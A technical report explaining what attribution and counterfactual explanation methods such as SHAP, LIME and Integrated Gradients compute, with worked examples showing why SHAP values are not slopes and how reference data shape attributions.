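# Using an explanation method to answer a question it was not built for: the assumptions involved and how to test them

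## What attribution and counterfactual methods compute

An explanation method takes a trained machine-learning model and one input and returns a statement about why the model gave its output. People want such statements because models are hard to read. A neural network may score loan applications well, but an applicant or a loan officer can learn almost nothing from its millions of parameters. Some explanation methods return an attribution, which is one number per input feature that measures the feature's share in or influence on a single output. Others return a counterfactual example, which is an altered version of the input, usually as close to the original as possible, that receives a different decision.

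A method's definition determines which question its output answers, but people also use the output to answer other questions, which this report calls reuse. For example, a bank might compute attributions to see why an applicant scored below the average, and an adviser might then tell the applicant to change the feature with the largest attribution. The adviser may well be right, but only if certain assumptions about the model hold, and the attributions alone do not show whether they do.

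Most discussions of reuse focus on five methods: gradient saliency, LIME, SHAP, Integrated Gradients and counterfactual examples. Together they compute three things that people often confuse: how the output responds to a small change in the input, how it differs from a typical output, and what change to the input would alter the decision. In the formulas below, $f$ is the model and $x$ is the input whose output we want to explain.

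### How the output responds to a small change

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, introduced gradient saliency for image classifiers. Let $S_c(I)$ be the score that the network computes for class $c$ on an image $I$, and let $I_0$ be the image in hand. Close to $I_0$, a linear function approximates the network:

$$S_c(I) \approx w^{T} I + b, \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}$$

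The vector $w$ holds one slope per pixel value, and $b$ is a constant. The saliency map is an attribution for an image, shown as a heat map over its pixels. In the original version, each pixel gets the magnitude of its slope or, in a colour image, the largest magnitude among its colour channels. Taking magnitudes removes the sign, so the map doesn't show whether brightening a highlighted pixel would raise or lower the score. The method evaluates the network only at $I_0$ and needs a single backward pass. The map is meant to show which pixels would have to change least to move the class score most.

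The same paper contains an early case of reuse. Simonyan and colleagues used the map to locate the object in an image because they expected the pixels with steep slopes to lie on it, though the map's definition doesn't guarantee this. Since the map might highlight only the most distinctive part of an object, they added a colour-based segmentation step to extend the region to the rest. They tested the method in the 2013 ImageNet localisation challenge, where the object positions were known. It partly worked, with an error rate of 46.4% against the winner's 29.9%, although their network had never trained on object positions.

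LIME replaces the slope at a point with a slope fitted over a region. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, first divide the input into parts that a person can recognise, such as words in a text or patches of similar pixels in an image. A list $z'$ of ones and zeros records which parts stay, and $z$ is the actual text or image with the other parts deleted or greyed out. LIME then solves

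$$\xi(x)=\arg\min_{g\in G}\;\sum_{z,z'}\pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z')\bigr)^2+\Omega(g), \qquad \pi_x(z)=e^{-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2}$$

Here $G$ is the set of candidate explanations, in this case weighted sums $g(z')=w\cdot z'$. $D$ is a distance between inputs and $\sigma$ sets the width of the neighbourhood, so $\pi_x(z)$ counts altered copies close to $x$ more heavily in the fit. The term $\Omega(g)$ penalises complexity; Ribeiro and colleagues use it to forbid more than $K$ non-zero weights. LIME fits the explanation by querying $f$ at many copies of the input with parts removed at random (5,000 in one of their timing examples). The solution $\xi(x)$ is a local linear model, which answers the question of which weighted sum of present and absent parts best matches $f$ near $x$.

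The weights of a local linear model are slopes, but in LIME the smallest possible step is the removal of a whole word or patch. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) object in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* that a function of zeros and ones does not truly approximate a model whose inputs vary continuously. A variant called C-LIME adds small random noise to the input values instead, so its weights are slopes in the ordinary sense. Ribeiro and colleagues cautioned that if the model is highly nonlinear even near $x$, there may be no faithful linear explanation. They suggested measuring how well the linear model fits on the altered copies and showing the result to the user.

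### How the output differs from a typical one

SHAP borrows from game theory a rule for dividing a team's earnings among its players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treat the features as the players and the model's output as the earnings. The SHAP value of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

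$F$ is the set of all $M$ features, $S$ is any subset of $F$ that leaves out feature $i$, and $|S|$ is the number of features in $S$. The subset value $v(S)$ is the model's average output when only the features in $S$ keep their values from $x$. The fraction is the proportion of all orderings in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. So $\phi_i$ is feature $i$'s contribution to the gap between this prediction and the average prediction, averaged over all orders of adding features.

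The model still needs a value for every feature outside $S$. The method treats these features as absent and takes replacement values for them from a set of inputs called the reference data, also known as the baseline or background.

Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, have an example small enough to work by hand. A moving company's model looks at two yes-or-no features, whether an applicant is male and whether the applicant lifts well, and outputs 1 (hire) only if both hold. In the reference data 50% of applicants are men who lift well, 40% are men who do not, and 10% are women who do not. There are no women who lift well. Take an applicant with both features, whose output is 1. The four subset values are:

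- With neither feature kept, the average output over the reference data is 0.5.
- With "male" kept and lifting drawn from the reference data, half the draws lift well, which gives 0.5.
- With lifting kept and sex drawn from the reference data, 90% of the draws are male, which gives 0.9.
- With both kept, the output is 1.

The two features can enter in two orders. If "male" enters first, it adds nothing (0.5 to 0.5) and lifting then adds 0.5. If lifting enters first, it adds 0.4 and "male" then adds 0.1. The SHAP values are the averages over the two orders, which are (0 + 0.1)/2 = 0.05 for "male" and (0.5 + 0.4)/2 = 0.45 for lifting.

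This is an odd result at first sight. The model treats its two features identically, the applicant has the same value in both, and yet one SHAP value is nine times the other. The asymmetry comes entirely from the reference data, where being male is common and so accounts for little of the applicant's distance from the average. Other ways of filling in absent features give other answers for the same model and applicant:

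| How absent features get their values | Neither kept | Male kept | Lifting kept | Both kept | SHAP value, male | SHAP value, lifting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal: from reference applicants, whatever the kept features are | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| Joint-marginal: each absent feature separately | 0.45 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.075 | 0.475 |
| Conditional: only from reference applicants who match the kept features | 0.5 | 0.556 | 1 | 1 | 0.028 | 0.472 |
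| Uniform: every possible value equally likely | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.375 | 0.375 |

Merrick and Taly conclude that an attribution contrasts the input with a chosen set of references. On that reading, the reference data are part of the question, so a SHAP value reported without them is incomplete. Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, add two more kinds of reference: fixed baselines and references that received a particular output. They showed eight versions of SHAP to 37 participants, including professional fraud analysts, across 3,735 case reviews, using the same bar-chart display each time. No version made decisions more accurate, though explanations made people more confident in their decisions. A bar chart looks the same whichever comparison produced it, so a reader's confidence is poor evidence that they understood which comparison it shows.

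Lundberg and Lee define SHAP's $v(S)$ with the conditional average, but their general-purpose algorithm, Kernel SHAP, assumes that the features are independent and so in effect uses the marginal average. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) point this out in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*. Because $M$ features have $2^M$ subsets, Kernel SHAP usually uses only a sample of them. It queries the model at inputs that take some features from $x$ and the rest from a reference, then fits a weighted sum to the results by regression.

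Integrated Gradients answers a question of the same type for deep networks, using a single baseline input $r$. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, define the attribution of feature $i$ as

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-r_i)\int_{0}^{1}\frac{\partial f\bigl(r+\alpha(x-r)\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

where $x_i$ and $r_i$ are the feature's values in the input and in the baseline, and $\alpha$ runs from 0 to 1 along the straight line between them. In words, the method multiplies the average slope along that line by the distance the feature travels. For images the baseline is often a black image, and for text a vector of zeros. The queries fall at evenly spaced points on the line; Sundararajan and colleagues found 20 to 300 of them enough in most cases. The question is how each feature contributed to the difference between the output at $x$ and the output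 at $r$.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients both satisfy completeness, which means that the attributions add up to the output minus the average output on the reference data. In the hiring example, 0.05 + 0.45 equals 1 − 0.5. With a single baseline, the average is $f(r)$. Sundararajan and colleagues advise developers to check the sum against the difference in outputs and to take more steps along the line if the two disagree.

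Completeness does not settle how to divide the total. Suppose a model outputs the smaller of two numbers, the input is (1, 3) and the baseline is (0, 0). The output rises from 0 to 1. Integrated Gradients credits the whole rise to the first feature, because it is the smaller one all along the straight line from baseline to input. The Shapley rule averages over the two orders in which the features can be switched from baseline to input. In each order the output rises only at the second switch, so each feature gets one half. Both answers are complete, and Sundararajan and colleagues themselves call a preference for one of them somewhat subjective. Each method has a proof that it alone satisfies some list of desirable properties, but the lists differ, and the original list for Integrated Gradients was insufficient. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*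 (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) cites counterexamples to it and offers four replacements.

### What change would alter the decision

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, wanted explanations that a person could act on or contest without understanding the model. Their standard case is a loan applicant who earns £30,000, is unsuccessful, and learns that an income of £45,000 would have secured the loan. To find such a statement, a program searches for a new input $x^{*}$ that solves

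$$\arg\min_{x^{*}}\max_{\lambda}\;\lambda\,\bigl(f(x^{*})-y^{*}\bigr)^2+d(x,x^{*}), \qquad d(x,x^{*})=\sum_{k}\frac{|x_k-x^{*}_k|}{\mathrm{MAD}_k}$$

The target output is $y^{*}$. The first term penalises missing the target and the second penalises distance from the original input. The program raises the weight $\lambda$ until the output is close enough to $y^{*}$. $\mathrm{MAD}_k$ is the median absolute deviation of feature $k$ in the data, a measure of its typical spread, so a change of £1,000 in income counts for less where incomes vary widely. Summing absolute differences tends to leave most features unchanged, which keeps the explanation short. The search queries the model at every step and runs from several random starting points, which can lead to different counterfactual examples.

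A counterfactual method is meant to find the smallest change to an input that gives a different decision, but a search may return a larger change. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, therefore distinguish strong counterfactuals, which are the nearest inputs with a different decision, from weak ones, which are any inputs with a different decision. Practical search programs guarantee only weak counterfactuals.

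Which counterfactual is nearest also depends on how distance is measured. Wachter and colleagues tried a plain squared distance on a model that predicts law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average, their entrance-exam score and their race, which the data code as 0 or 1. The search returned race values such as 0.9 and −0.3. When they forced race to be 0 or 1, the search returned grade averages of −1.6 and 8.4. Dividing each feature's difference by that feature's spread brought the grades back into a sensible range, though they still had to restrict race to 0 or 1.

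### Inputs that could not exist

A perturbation set consists of the altered inputs on which a method queries the model to produce its explanation. These inputs need not resemble anything real. In the hiring example, the subset value of 0.9 for lifting is an average over men and women who lift well, but the reference data contain no women who lift well.

Splicing causes the trouble because real features constrain one another, and replacing one while holding the others fixed can break the constraint. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (Frye, Rowat and Feige, 2019) gives an example from census data, where a splice can produce a person who has never married but whose household role is "husband". Kumar and colleagues describe a model with three features, the third of which is the product of the first two. If a splice keeps the first two and takes the third from another data point, the third will almost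 certainly not equal their product. The training data contains no such inputs, so the model's output on them depends on how it happens to extrapolate, and the explanation is still calculated from that output.

Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, measured how often marginal replacement gives wrong explanations, using artificial data for which the correct explanation was known. Each ordinary data point had 20 features, all noisy readings of the same hidden 0 or 1. In the outliers, the first five features were noisy readings of the opposite value, so a correct explanation had to give those five the largest SHAP values. The outlier detector made no errors, but with marginal replacement the explanations were wrong in a quarter of cases at the lowest noise level and two thirds at the highest. Conditional replacement made far fewer errors. In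 a second experiment, they trained a model to predict income and then fine-tuned a copy to suppress its dependence on sex. Marginal replacement gave sex a SHAP value of zero in the second model, even though the two models gave the same prediction for 98.5% of the real people in the data.

Conditional replacement has a drawback too. Merrick and Taly consider a second hiring model that accepts every man and ignores lifting. Conditional replacement still gives both features 0.05, because everyone who lifts well in the reference data is male. Kumar and colleagues call the choice between the two methods a catch-22. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) argues instead that marginal replacement suits questions about what a particular model does with its inputs, and conditional replacement suits questions about correlations in the data. This view is more helpful for judging reuse because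 it ties the choice to a question, but marginal replacement still creates impossible inputs. Marginal replacement is also not an experiment on the world, since it changes the numbers going into the model but not the real quantities they represent (*Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, 2022).

Integrated Gradients and counterfactual search can also use inputs unlike real data. The usual text baseline for Integrated Gradients, a vector of zeros, doesn't correspond to any valid text. Counterfactual search on images is mathematically the same task as finding an adversarial perturbation, a change that flips the classification but is too small for people to notice. Wachter and colleagues suggest that such images lie slightly outside the space of real ones, and warn that a counterfactual example must be possible as well as close to the original.

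### Three answers from one model

A model with one feature can show how the three questions differ. Sundararajan and colleagues use $f(x)=1-\max(0,\,1-x)$, which rises with slope 1 until $x=1$ and then stays at 1. Suppose the input is $x=2$, the baseline is 0, and an output of at least 0.5 means approval.

The gradient at $x=2$ is 0 because the function is flat there. Integrated Gradients returns 1 because the slope is 1 over half of the path and 0 over the other half, and the path has length 2. The nearest refused input lies just below 0.5, so the decision changes only if $x$ falls by a little more than 1.5. All three numbers are correct, but it would be wrong to conclude from the gradient of 0 that the feature is irrelevant. The function is saturated at $x=2$, which means that its output hardly responds to small changes in $x$, although a larger change would move it. The textbook chapter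 *Saliency Maps* explains that gradient saliency gives a saturated unit no importance.

Many readers instead want to know how the output would change if a feature took a specific other value. In this example, changing the feature from 2 to 1.5 leaves the output unchanged, while changing it from 2 to 0 lowers the output by 1. The attribution of 1 is therefore the right answer for a change to the baseline of 0 but the wrong answer for a change to 1.5.

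These distinctions would matter little if the model were linear. Lundberg and Lee show that for a linear model with weights $w_i$ and independent features, the SHAP value is $w_i(x_i-E[x_i])$, the slope times the feature's distance from its average. Anyone who knows that distance can recover the slope and use it to calculate the output after any change to the feature. Linearity, the assumption that the model acts as a weighted sum over the whole range in question, justifies this conversion.

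A weaker assumption, gradient locality, is that the slope at a point still holds some distance away. At $x=2$ in the example, this is true for a decrease of up to 1 but not for a larger one. Günther and colleagues proved that if a model can be any differentiable function, its gradient at a point places no useful restriction on its other predictions. The gradient does usefully restrict them if the limits on the model's steepness and curvature are low enough.

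Comparisons between attribution methods often assume that the methods probed the same inputs. LIME and Kernel SHAP both switch features on and off, but LIME gives most weight to copies that resemble the original, and Kernel SHAP to copies with very few or nearly all of the features present. Gradient saliency covers only the immediate surroundings of $x$. Han and colleagues proved that all the attribution methods above fit linear models over different sets of inputs, so two attributions for the same prediction can differ even when each accurately describes the model on its own set.

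## SHAP values read as the slopes of a local linear model

A SHAP chart lists the features of one input, each with a positive or negative number. Readers can mistake these numbers for slopes and conclude that a small increase in a feature with a large positive value would raise the output, while the same increase in a feature with a value near zero would hardly change it. Common descriptions of SHAP encourage this mistake. Researchers call it a local method because it explains one prediction at a time. *On Locality of Local Explanation Models* (Ghalebikesabi, Ter-Minassian and colleagues, 2021) notes that people often describe SHAP and LIME as fitting a local surrogate, a simple model that imitates the original near one input. Kernel SHAP does fit a linear model with the SHAP values as its coefficients, but these would be slopes if it were an ordinary regression on the feature values.

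### Switches in place of feature values

The linear model in Kernel SHAP never receives the feature values. Lundberg and Lee define it as

$$g(z')=\phi_0+\sum_{i=1}^{M}\phi_i z'_i,\qquad z'_i\in\{0,1\}$$

Each $z'_i$ is a switch: 1 means feature $i$ has its value from the input, and 0 means it has its values from the reference data. The coefficient $\phi_i$ is the slope with respect to this switch, so it measures the change in $g$ when the feature goes from its reference values to its input value. No setting of the switches corresponds to raising the feature by one unit.

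The fit is not local in the everyday sense either. The regression gives infinite weight to two settings, so $g$ must exactly match the prediction when all switches are on and the average output when all are off. That average is taken over all the reference data, most of which may lie far from the input.

Take the model $f=3a+2b$, with reference means of 1 for $a$ and 4 for $b$, and the input $(2,4)$:

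| Switch for $a$ | Switch for $b$ | Average output |
|---|---|---|
| off | off | 3·1 + 2·4 = 11 |
| on | off | 3·2 + 2·4 = 14 |
| off | on | 3·1 + 2·4 = 11 |
| on | on | 3·2 + 2·4 = 14 |

The function $g=11+3z'_a+0z'_b$ fits all four rows exactly, so the SHAP values are (3, 0), while the slopes are (3, 2). Raising $b$ by one unit would raise the output by 2, but $b$ gets a SHAP value of zero because its value in this input equals its mean. The SHAP value of $a$ matches its slope only because $a$ is exactly one unit above its mean. If $a$ were 3, its SHAP value would be 6, and if $a$ were 0, it would be −3.

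The same reasoning gives the linear-model formula from the previous section in two steps. For a linear model with weights $w_j$, constant $c$ and independent features, the average output with the features in $S$ switched on is

$$v(S)=c+\sum_{j\in S}w_jx_j+\sum_{j\notin S}w_jE[x_j]$$

Switching on feature $i$ replaces $w_iE[x_i]$ with $w_ix_i$, and this changes $v$ by the same amount whichever other features are already on. Averaging over all orders leaves that amount unchanged, so

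$$\phi_i=w_i\,(x_i-E[x_i])$$

A SHAP value is in units of the output, while a slope is in units of output per unit of the feature. If a bank records income in thousands of pounds instead of pounds, the slope for income becomes a thousand times larger, but its SHAP value stays the same.

When features are correlated, the formula still holds with marginal replacement but not with conditional replacement. *Shapley Residuals*, by Kumar, Scheidegger and colleagues, works through the model $x_1+3x_2$, whose features have mean 0, variance 1 and correlation $\alpha$. At the input (1, 1), the conditional SHAP values are $1+\alpha$ and $3-\alpha$. They equal the weights when $\alpha$ is 0, and both approach 2 as $\alpha$ approaches 1, even though one slope is still three times the other. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) recommends that any paper presenting SHAP values name the version it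 computes. Without that information, a reader cannot tell whether the linear formula applies.

### A model with a curve

In a linear model with marginal replacement, a SHAP value at least has the right sign for a feature above its mean. A curve can remove even that. Let $f=4a(1-a)+b$, with $a$ and $b$ independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and take the input (0.7, 0.5). The two parts of the model do not interact, so each SHAP value is the part's value at the input minus its average:

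$$\phi_a=4(0.7)(0.3)-\tfrac{2}{3}\approx+0.17,\qquad \phi_b=0.5-0.5=0$$

The slopes are $4(1-2\cdot0.7)=-1.6$ for $a$ and 1 for $b$. Raising $a$ from 0.7 to 0.8 lowers the output by 0.20, and increasing $b$ by 0.1 raises it by 0.10. Someone who read the SHAP values as slopes would instead expect a small increase in $a$ to raise the output and a small increase in $b$ to leave it unchanged.

The SHAP values are correct. The curve peaks at $a=0.5$, and at 0.7 it is falling but still above its average height. The sign of a SHAP value also depends on the reference data. If the only reference is the mean input (0.5, 0.5), the SHAP value of $a$ is $0.84-1=-0.16$, because the output is now compared with the peak of the curve.

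### Eight methods as linear fits

The framework that Han and colleagues used to show that attribution methods are linear fits also shows which of them return slopes. In it, an explanation is the simple model $g^*$ that solves

$$g^*=\arg\min_{g\in G}\;E_{\xi\sim Z}\;\ell(f,g,x,\xi)$$

Here $\xi$ is random noise that alters the input $x$, and its distribution $Z$ defines the neighbourhood. The loss $\ell$ measures how much $f$ and $g$ disagree on the altered inputs, comparing either their outputs or their slopes. Han and colleagues call the slope comparison gradient matching. Eight methods fit the scheme when $G$ is the set of linear models. Three have not come up yet: SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input, Gradient × Input multiplies each slope by the feature's value, and Occlusion sets one feature at a time to zero and records the change in output.

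| Method | Altered inputs | The loss compares | Weights returned if $f$ is linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient saliency | $x$ plus vanishingly small noise | slopes | $w_i$ |
| SmoothGrad | $x$ plus Gaussian noise | slopes | $w_i$ |
| C-LIME | $x$ plus Gaussian noise | outputs | $w_i$ |
| Integrated Gradients | $x$ scaled by a factor between 0 and 1 | slopes | $w_ix_i$ |
| Gradient × Input | $x$ scaled by a factor close to 1 | slopes | $w_ix_i$ |
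| LIME | features switched off, mostly a few at a time | outputs | $w_ix_i$ |
| Kernel SHAP | features switched off, mostly very few or nearly all | outputs | $w_ix_i$ |
| Occlusion | one feature switched off | outputs | $w_ix_i$ |

The last column shows the result of Han and colleagues' model-recovery test. A method passes if it returns the model's weights when the model is linear, since a linear explanation can match a linear model perfectly. The three methods that add noise to the feature values pass for continuous features. The other five fail because they return each weight multiplied by its input. This framework sets switched-off features to zero, so the weight is multiplied by $x_i$ instead of the $x_i-E[x_i]$ in the SHAP formula.

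Han and colleagues trace the failure to the loss, where the five failing methods multiply the explanation's weights by the switch or the scaling factor. Multiplying the weights by the altered feature values instead would let the fit recover $w_i$. This repair does not always work for switches. If the model contains a sine wave that completes a whole number of half-cycles between zero and the feature's value, the wave is zero at both switch positions, and no fit to those two points can detect it. Han and colleagues therefore recommend noise-based methods for continuous features and switch-based methods for yes-or-no features, where flipping the value is the only possible change. None of the eight methods is suitable for features with several discrete values.

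The test rules out reading $w_i(x_i-E[x_i])$ as a slope. It does not show that SHAP is defective, because it assumes that the user wants slopes, and the same expression is the correct answer for a user who wants the difference from a typical output.

Han and colleagues prove that no method can give one linear explanation that works everywhere, a result they call a no-free-lunch theorem. Let $d(f,G)$ be the smallest worst-case error that any member of $G$ achieves over the whole input space. Then for any explanation $g^*$, however accurate in its own neighbourhood, there is another neighbourhood of the same input where its largest error is at least $d(f,G)$.

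To prove this, let $x_{\text{adv}}$ be the input where $g^*$ has its largest error, and let the second neighbourhood be the points on the straight line from $x$ to $x_{\text{adv}}$. The largest error of $g^*$ on this line is then its largest error anywhere, which cannot be smaller than the smallest worst-case error of any member of $G$.

In the curved example, every linear model differs from $f$ by at least 0.5 somewhere in the range of $a$. The tangent at $a=0.7$ is very accurate nearby but is off by 1.96 at $a=0$. The theorem is weaker than its name may suggest, because it doesn't specify how far away the bad neighbourhood is and places no limit on explanations of a linear model, for which $d(f,G)=0$. It does mean that an explanation can be called accurate only for a stated neighbourhood.

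Han and colleagues ran three experiments on two data sets: World Health Organization records of life expectancy, with 2,938 observations and 20 features, and HELOC, a set of 9,871 applications for home-equity credit with 24 features. For each data set, they trained a linear or logistic regression and three small neural networks, then explained the models' predictions for 100 randomly chosen test cases.

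- In the first experiment they compared the standard software for seven methods with the matching linear fits. The two versions gave very similar explanations. The methods also formed two clusters, with gradient saliency and SmoothGrad in one and the five weight-times-input methods in the other.
- The second was the model-recovery test on the regressions. Gradient saliency and SmoothGrad returned the model's weights, and the other five returned the weights multiplied by the input.
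- In the third they altered the features that each method ranked as least important and measured how much the prediction moved. When they set those features to zero, the weight-times-input methods had picked them best. When they added small noise instead, gradient saliency and SmoothGrad had.

The third result matters when comparing explanation methods, because the choice of alteration largely determines which method performs best. However, the data were only a mild test of nonlinearity. On the credit data, the networks reached 75% accuracy and logistic regression reached 74%, so the networks may have had little curvature to explain.

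Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, used the Lorenz equations, a standard chaotic system that is strongly nonlinear and has three variables. Their network forecast the three variables a short time ahead almost perfectly ($R^2=0.9999$). Because the equations are known, they could calculate reference slopes and attributions without the network. Across 500 states, the results fell into three groups: slopes, slopes weighted by the input, and attributions relative to a chosen baseline, which included SHAP and Integrated Gradients. Each reference calculation fell in the group it was designed to match. Multiplying by the input removed nearly all the agreement with the slopes, leaving correlations between −0.08 and 0.02 when signs were taken into account. The gap between slopes and attributions is therefore not caused by a badly trained model.

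Bordt and von Luxburg (2022), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, argue that SHAP values depend on the coordinates of the input and not on the model's behaviour in the surrounding neighbourhood. On this view, SHAP does not perform local function approximation, and its values have nothing to do with the model's gradient. In an extreme example, adding $0.01\sin(10{,}000(a-0.7))$ to the curved function above changes both the output at any point and the SHAP value of $a$ at 0.7 by at most 0.01, but raises the slope at 0.7 from −1.6 to 98.4. Decision trees are a more ordinary example. A tree's output is flat between its thresholds, so its slopes are zero at almost every input, while its SHAP values usually are not.

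The disagreement with Han and colleagues is mostly about the word "local". Kernel SHAP does fit a linear model, but their neighbourhood for it is the set of all switch settings, which includes inputs far from $x$. Bordt and von Luxburg are right that the model's coefficients do not describe small changes around $x$.

### Recovering a slope from SHAP values

Where the linear formula holds, dividing a SHAP value by the feature's distance from its mean gives the slope. In the first example, this is 3/1 = 3 for $a$. For $b$ it is 0/0, so the reader would need a second input with a different $b$ to find the slope. Deep SHAP, a version for neural networks that Lundberg and Lee introduced in the same paper, uses this ratio to pass attributions back through the layers.

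Dividing a SHAP value by the feature's distance from its mean fails to recover the slope when the model is curved. For the input (0.7, 0.5), it gives 0.17/0.2 ≈ 0.87 for $a$, but the slope is −1.6. Using the mean as the only reference gives −0.16/0.2 = −0.8, which is the average slope between 0.5 and 0.7, not the slope at the input.

A test on a linear model also doesn't show that the conversion is safe for nonlinear models. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) notes that SHAP, Integrated Gradients and the gradient times the distance from the baseline are algebraically identical for a linear probe (a linear model trained on a network's internal features). The paper treats their perfect agreement as a check on its code and turns to a nonlinear network, where the three can differ, for a meaningful comparison.

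If a curved model is additive, there is a better way to use SHAP values than reading them as slopes. An additive model is a sum of separate functions of any shape, one for each feature. Bordt and von Luxburg prove that marginal SHAP values recover these functions exactly, up to a constant, even when the features depend on one another. Conditional SHAP values do so only if the features are independent. Plotting a feature's marginal SHAP values against the feature's value for many inputs therefore traces the model's curve for that feature. Bordt and von Luxburg tried this with the standard Kernel SHAP software on an additive model with a step-shaped curve, and the points lay almost exactly on the steps.

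The slope is then the steepness of the plotted curve. In the example, the SHAP value of $a$ is 0.293 at $a=0.6$ and −0.027 at $a=0.8$, so the curve falls by 0.32 over a distance of 0.2, which gives a slope of −1.6. A single SHAP value gives only the height of the curve at one point, which is not enough to determine its slope.

### Interactions and Shapley residuals

Most complex models are not additive, because the effect of one feature depends on the others. Bordt and von Luxburg show what happens to such interactions. Any model can be written as a sum of single-feature functions $f_i$, two-feature functions $f_{ij}$ and so on, and the SHAP value is

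$$\phi_i=f_i+\frac{1}{2}\sum_{j}f_{ij}+\frac{1}{3}\sum_{j<k}f_{ijk}+\dots$$

where each sum runs over the other features. Each interaction is split equally among the features involved. Two inputs with the same value of feature $i$ can therefore have different SHAP values for it, and the plotted points scatter vertically instead of forming a clean curve. A wide scatter warns the reader not to take slopes from the plot. A single chart gives no such warning, since the same SHAP values can come from separate effects or from interactions.

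Kumar and colleagues show that models with the same SHAP values can have different slopes. Their two example models are $x_1+x_2+x_3$ and $x_1+2x_2x_3$, with independent features that have mean zero. At the input (1, 1, 1), every SHAP value in both models is 1, but the slopes are (1, 1, 1) in the first and (1, 2, 2) in the second. To detect the difference, they introduce the Shapley residual, which measures what the SHAP value leaves out.

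The calculation starts from feature $i$'s contribution to every subset of the other features. If the feature always contributes the same amount, its SHAP value loses nothing. Otherwise, a least-squares fit finds the closest approximation to these contributions that one consistent assignment of values to subsets could produce:

$$r_i=\nabla_i v-\nabla v_i$$

The vector $\nabla_i v$ lists the changes in $v$ when feature $i$ joins each subset, with zeros where another feature joins. The vector $\nabla v_i$ lists all the changes in the fitted assignment $v_i$. The residual $r_i$ is the difference between these two vectors, and it is zero exactly when feature $i$ does not interact with any other feature. In the second model above, $x_2$ and $x_3$ have non-zero residuals, and $x_1$ has a residual of zero.

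They also tried residuals on a decision tree that predicts whether an office is occupied from the light level and the hour. For a light level of 320 at hour 10, the average outputs were 0.24 with neither feature fixed, 0.40 with only light fixed, 0.25 with only the hour fixed and 0.01 with both fixed. Fixing light therefore adds 0.16 if it is fixed first and subtracts 0.24 if it is fixed second. These two effects nearly cancel in the SHAP value for light, which is their average, −0.04, so light looks irrelevant.

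With two features, the length of the residual is half the gap between the two contributions, here 0.20. Kumar and colleagues divide this by the overall size of the contributions to compare cases, which gives about 0.69. The highest possible value for two features is 0.71, so this SHAP value is close to the least informative possible.

Residuals detect interactions but not curvature. In $4a(1-a)+b$, both marginal residuals are zero, although the SHAP value of $a$ has the opposite sign to its slope. A zero residual shows that the feature acts alone, which supports plotting its curve, but not that its SHAP value is a slope. The exact calculation also needs every subset of features, which limits it to about 20 to 30 features. Kumar and colleagues did not test whether seeing residuals helps people make better judgements.

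### Local reference data

Another remedy is to change the reference data that SHAP compares the input with. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues start with a model that outputs $2x_2^2$ when $x_1$ is positive and $-x_2^2$ otherwise. With $x_2$ fixed at 2 and standard normal reference data, the SHAP value of $x_1$ is 3.75 for every positive $x_1$. It is therefore the same just above zero, where a small decrease in $x_1$ would change the output from 8 to −4, and far above zero, where a small change would have no effect.

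Their alternative, Neighbourhood SHAP, gives each reference a weight of $\exp(-D^2/\sigma^2)$, where $D$ is its distance from the input in the features being replaced and $\sigma$ is the bandwidth. References close to the input then dominate the average. In the threshold example, the attribution of $x_1$ shrinks as the input moves away from the threshold. A very large bandwidth gives ordinary Kernel SHAP. Changing the bandwidth requires no new queries to the model, so they suggest plotting the attributions over a range of bandwidths.

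In a model of daily bike rentals, temperature on an unusually warm day had a positive SHAP value but a negative Neighbourhood SHAP value at small bandwidths. The data weakly support this change of sign. Rentals rise with temperature overall (a correlation of 0.47), but among days about as warm as this one the correlation was −0.08. Correlations in the data are also only indirect evidence about the model's behaviour, a problem discussed in a later section. A more direct test used tree-based models on four data sets. Attributions computed with small bandwidths predicted the models' outputs near the input significantly better than those computed with large ones. The benefit was smaller when there were many features, probably because distances are less informative in high dimensions.

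Neighbourhood SHAP values are still not slopes. As the bandwidth shrinks, the references become almost identical to the input and all the attributions go to zero. In a linear model with independent features, the attribution is the weight times the difference between the feature's value and its local average, so the sign still depends on which side of that average the input lies. The method compares the input with similar cases, which is often closer to what a reader wants than a comparison with all cases.

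Fitting an actual linear model near the input can also give misleading slopes. In the threshold example, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues fitted one at points just below the threshold, where raising $x_2$ lowers the output. The fit gave $x_2$ a positive weight because the neighbourhood included points above the threshold. They conclude that a local linear model is trustworthy only if it matches the original model well, which the user has to check.

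### Readers who have only the chart

Reading SHAP values as slopes does most harm to people who receive only a finished chart, such as a regulator reviewing an insurer's model, because they can't change a feature slightly and see what happens. Raymond Sheh, a researcher at Johns Hopkins University, spoke to such an audience in a personal capacity on 24 February 2026, at a book club of the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, the organisation of US state insurance regulators. In his slides, *Shapley Values and the Reason for Explanation* (Sheh, 2026), he warned that a SHAP chart is valid for a single case and "doesn't tell you about what happens in response to a small change".

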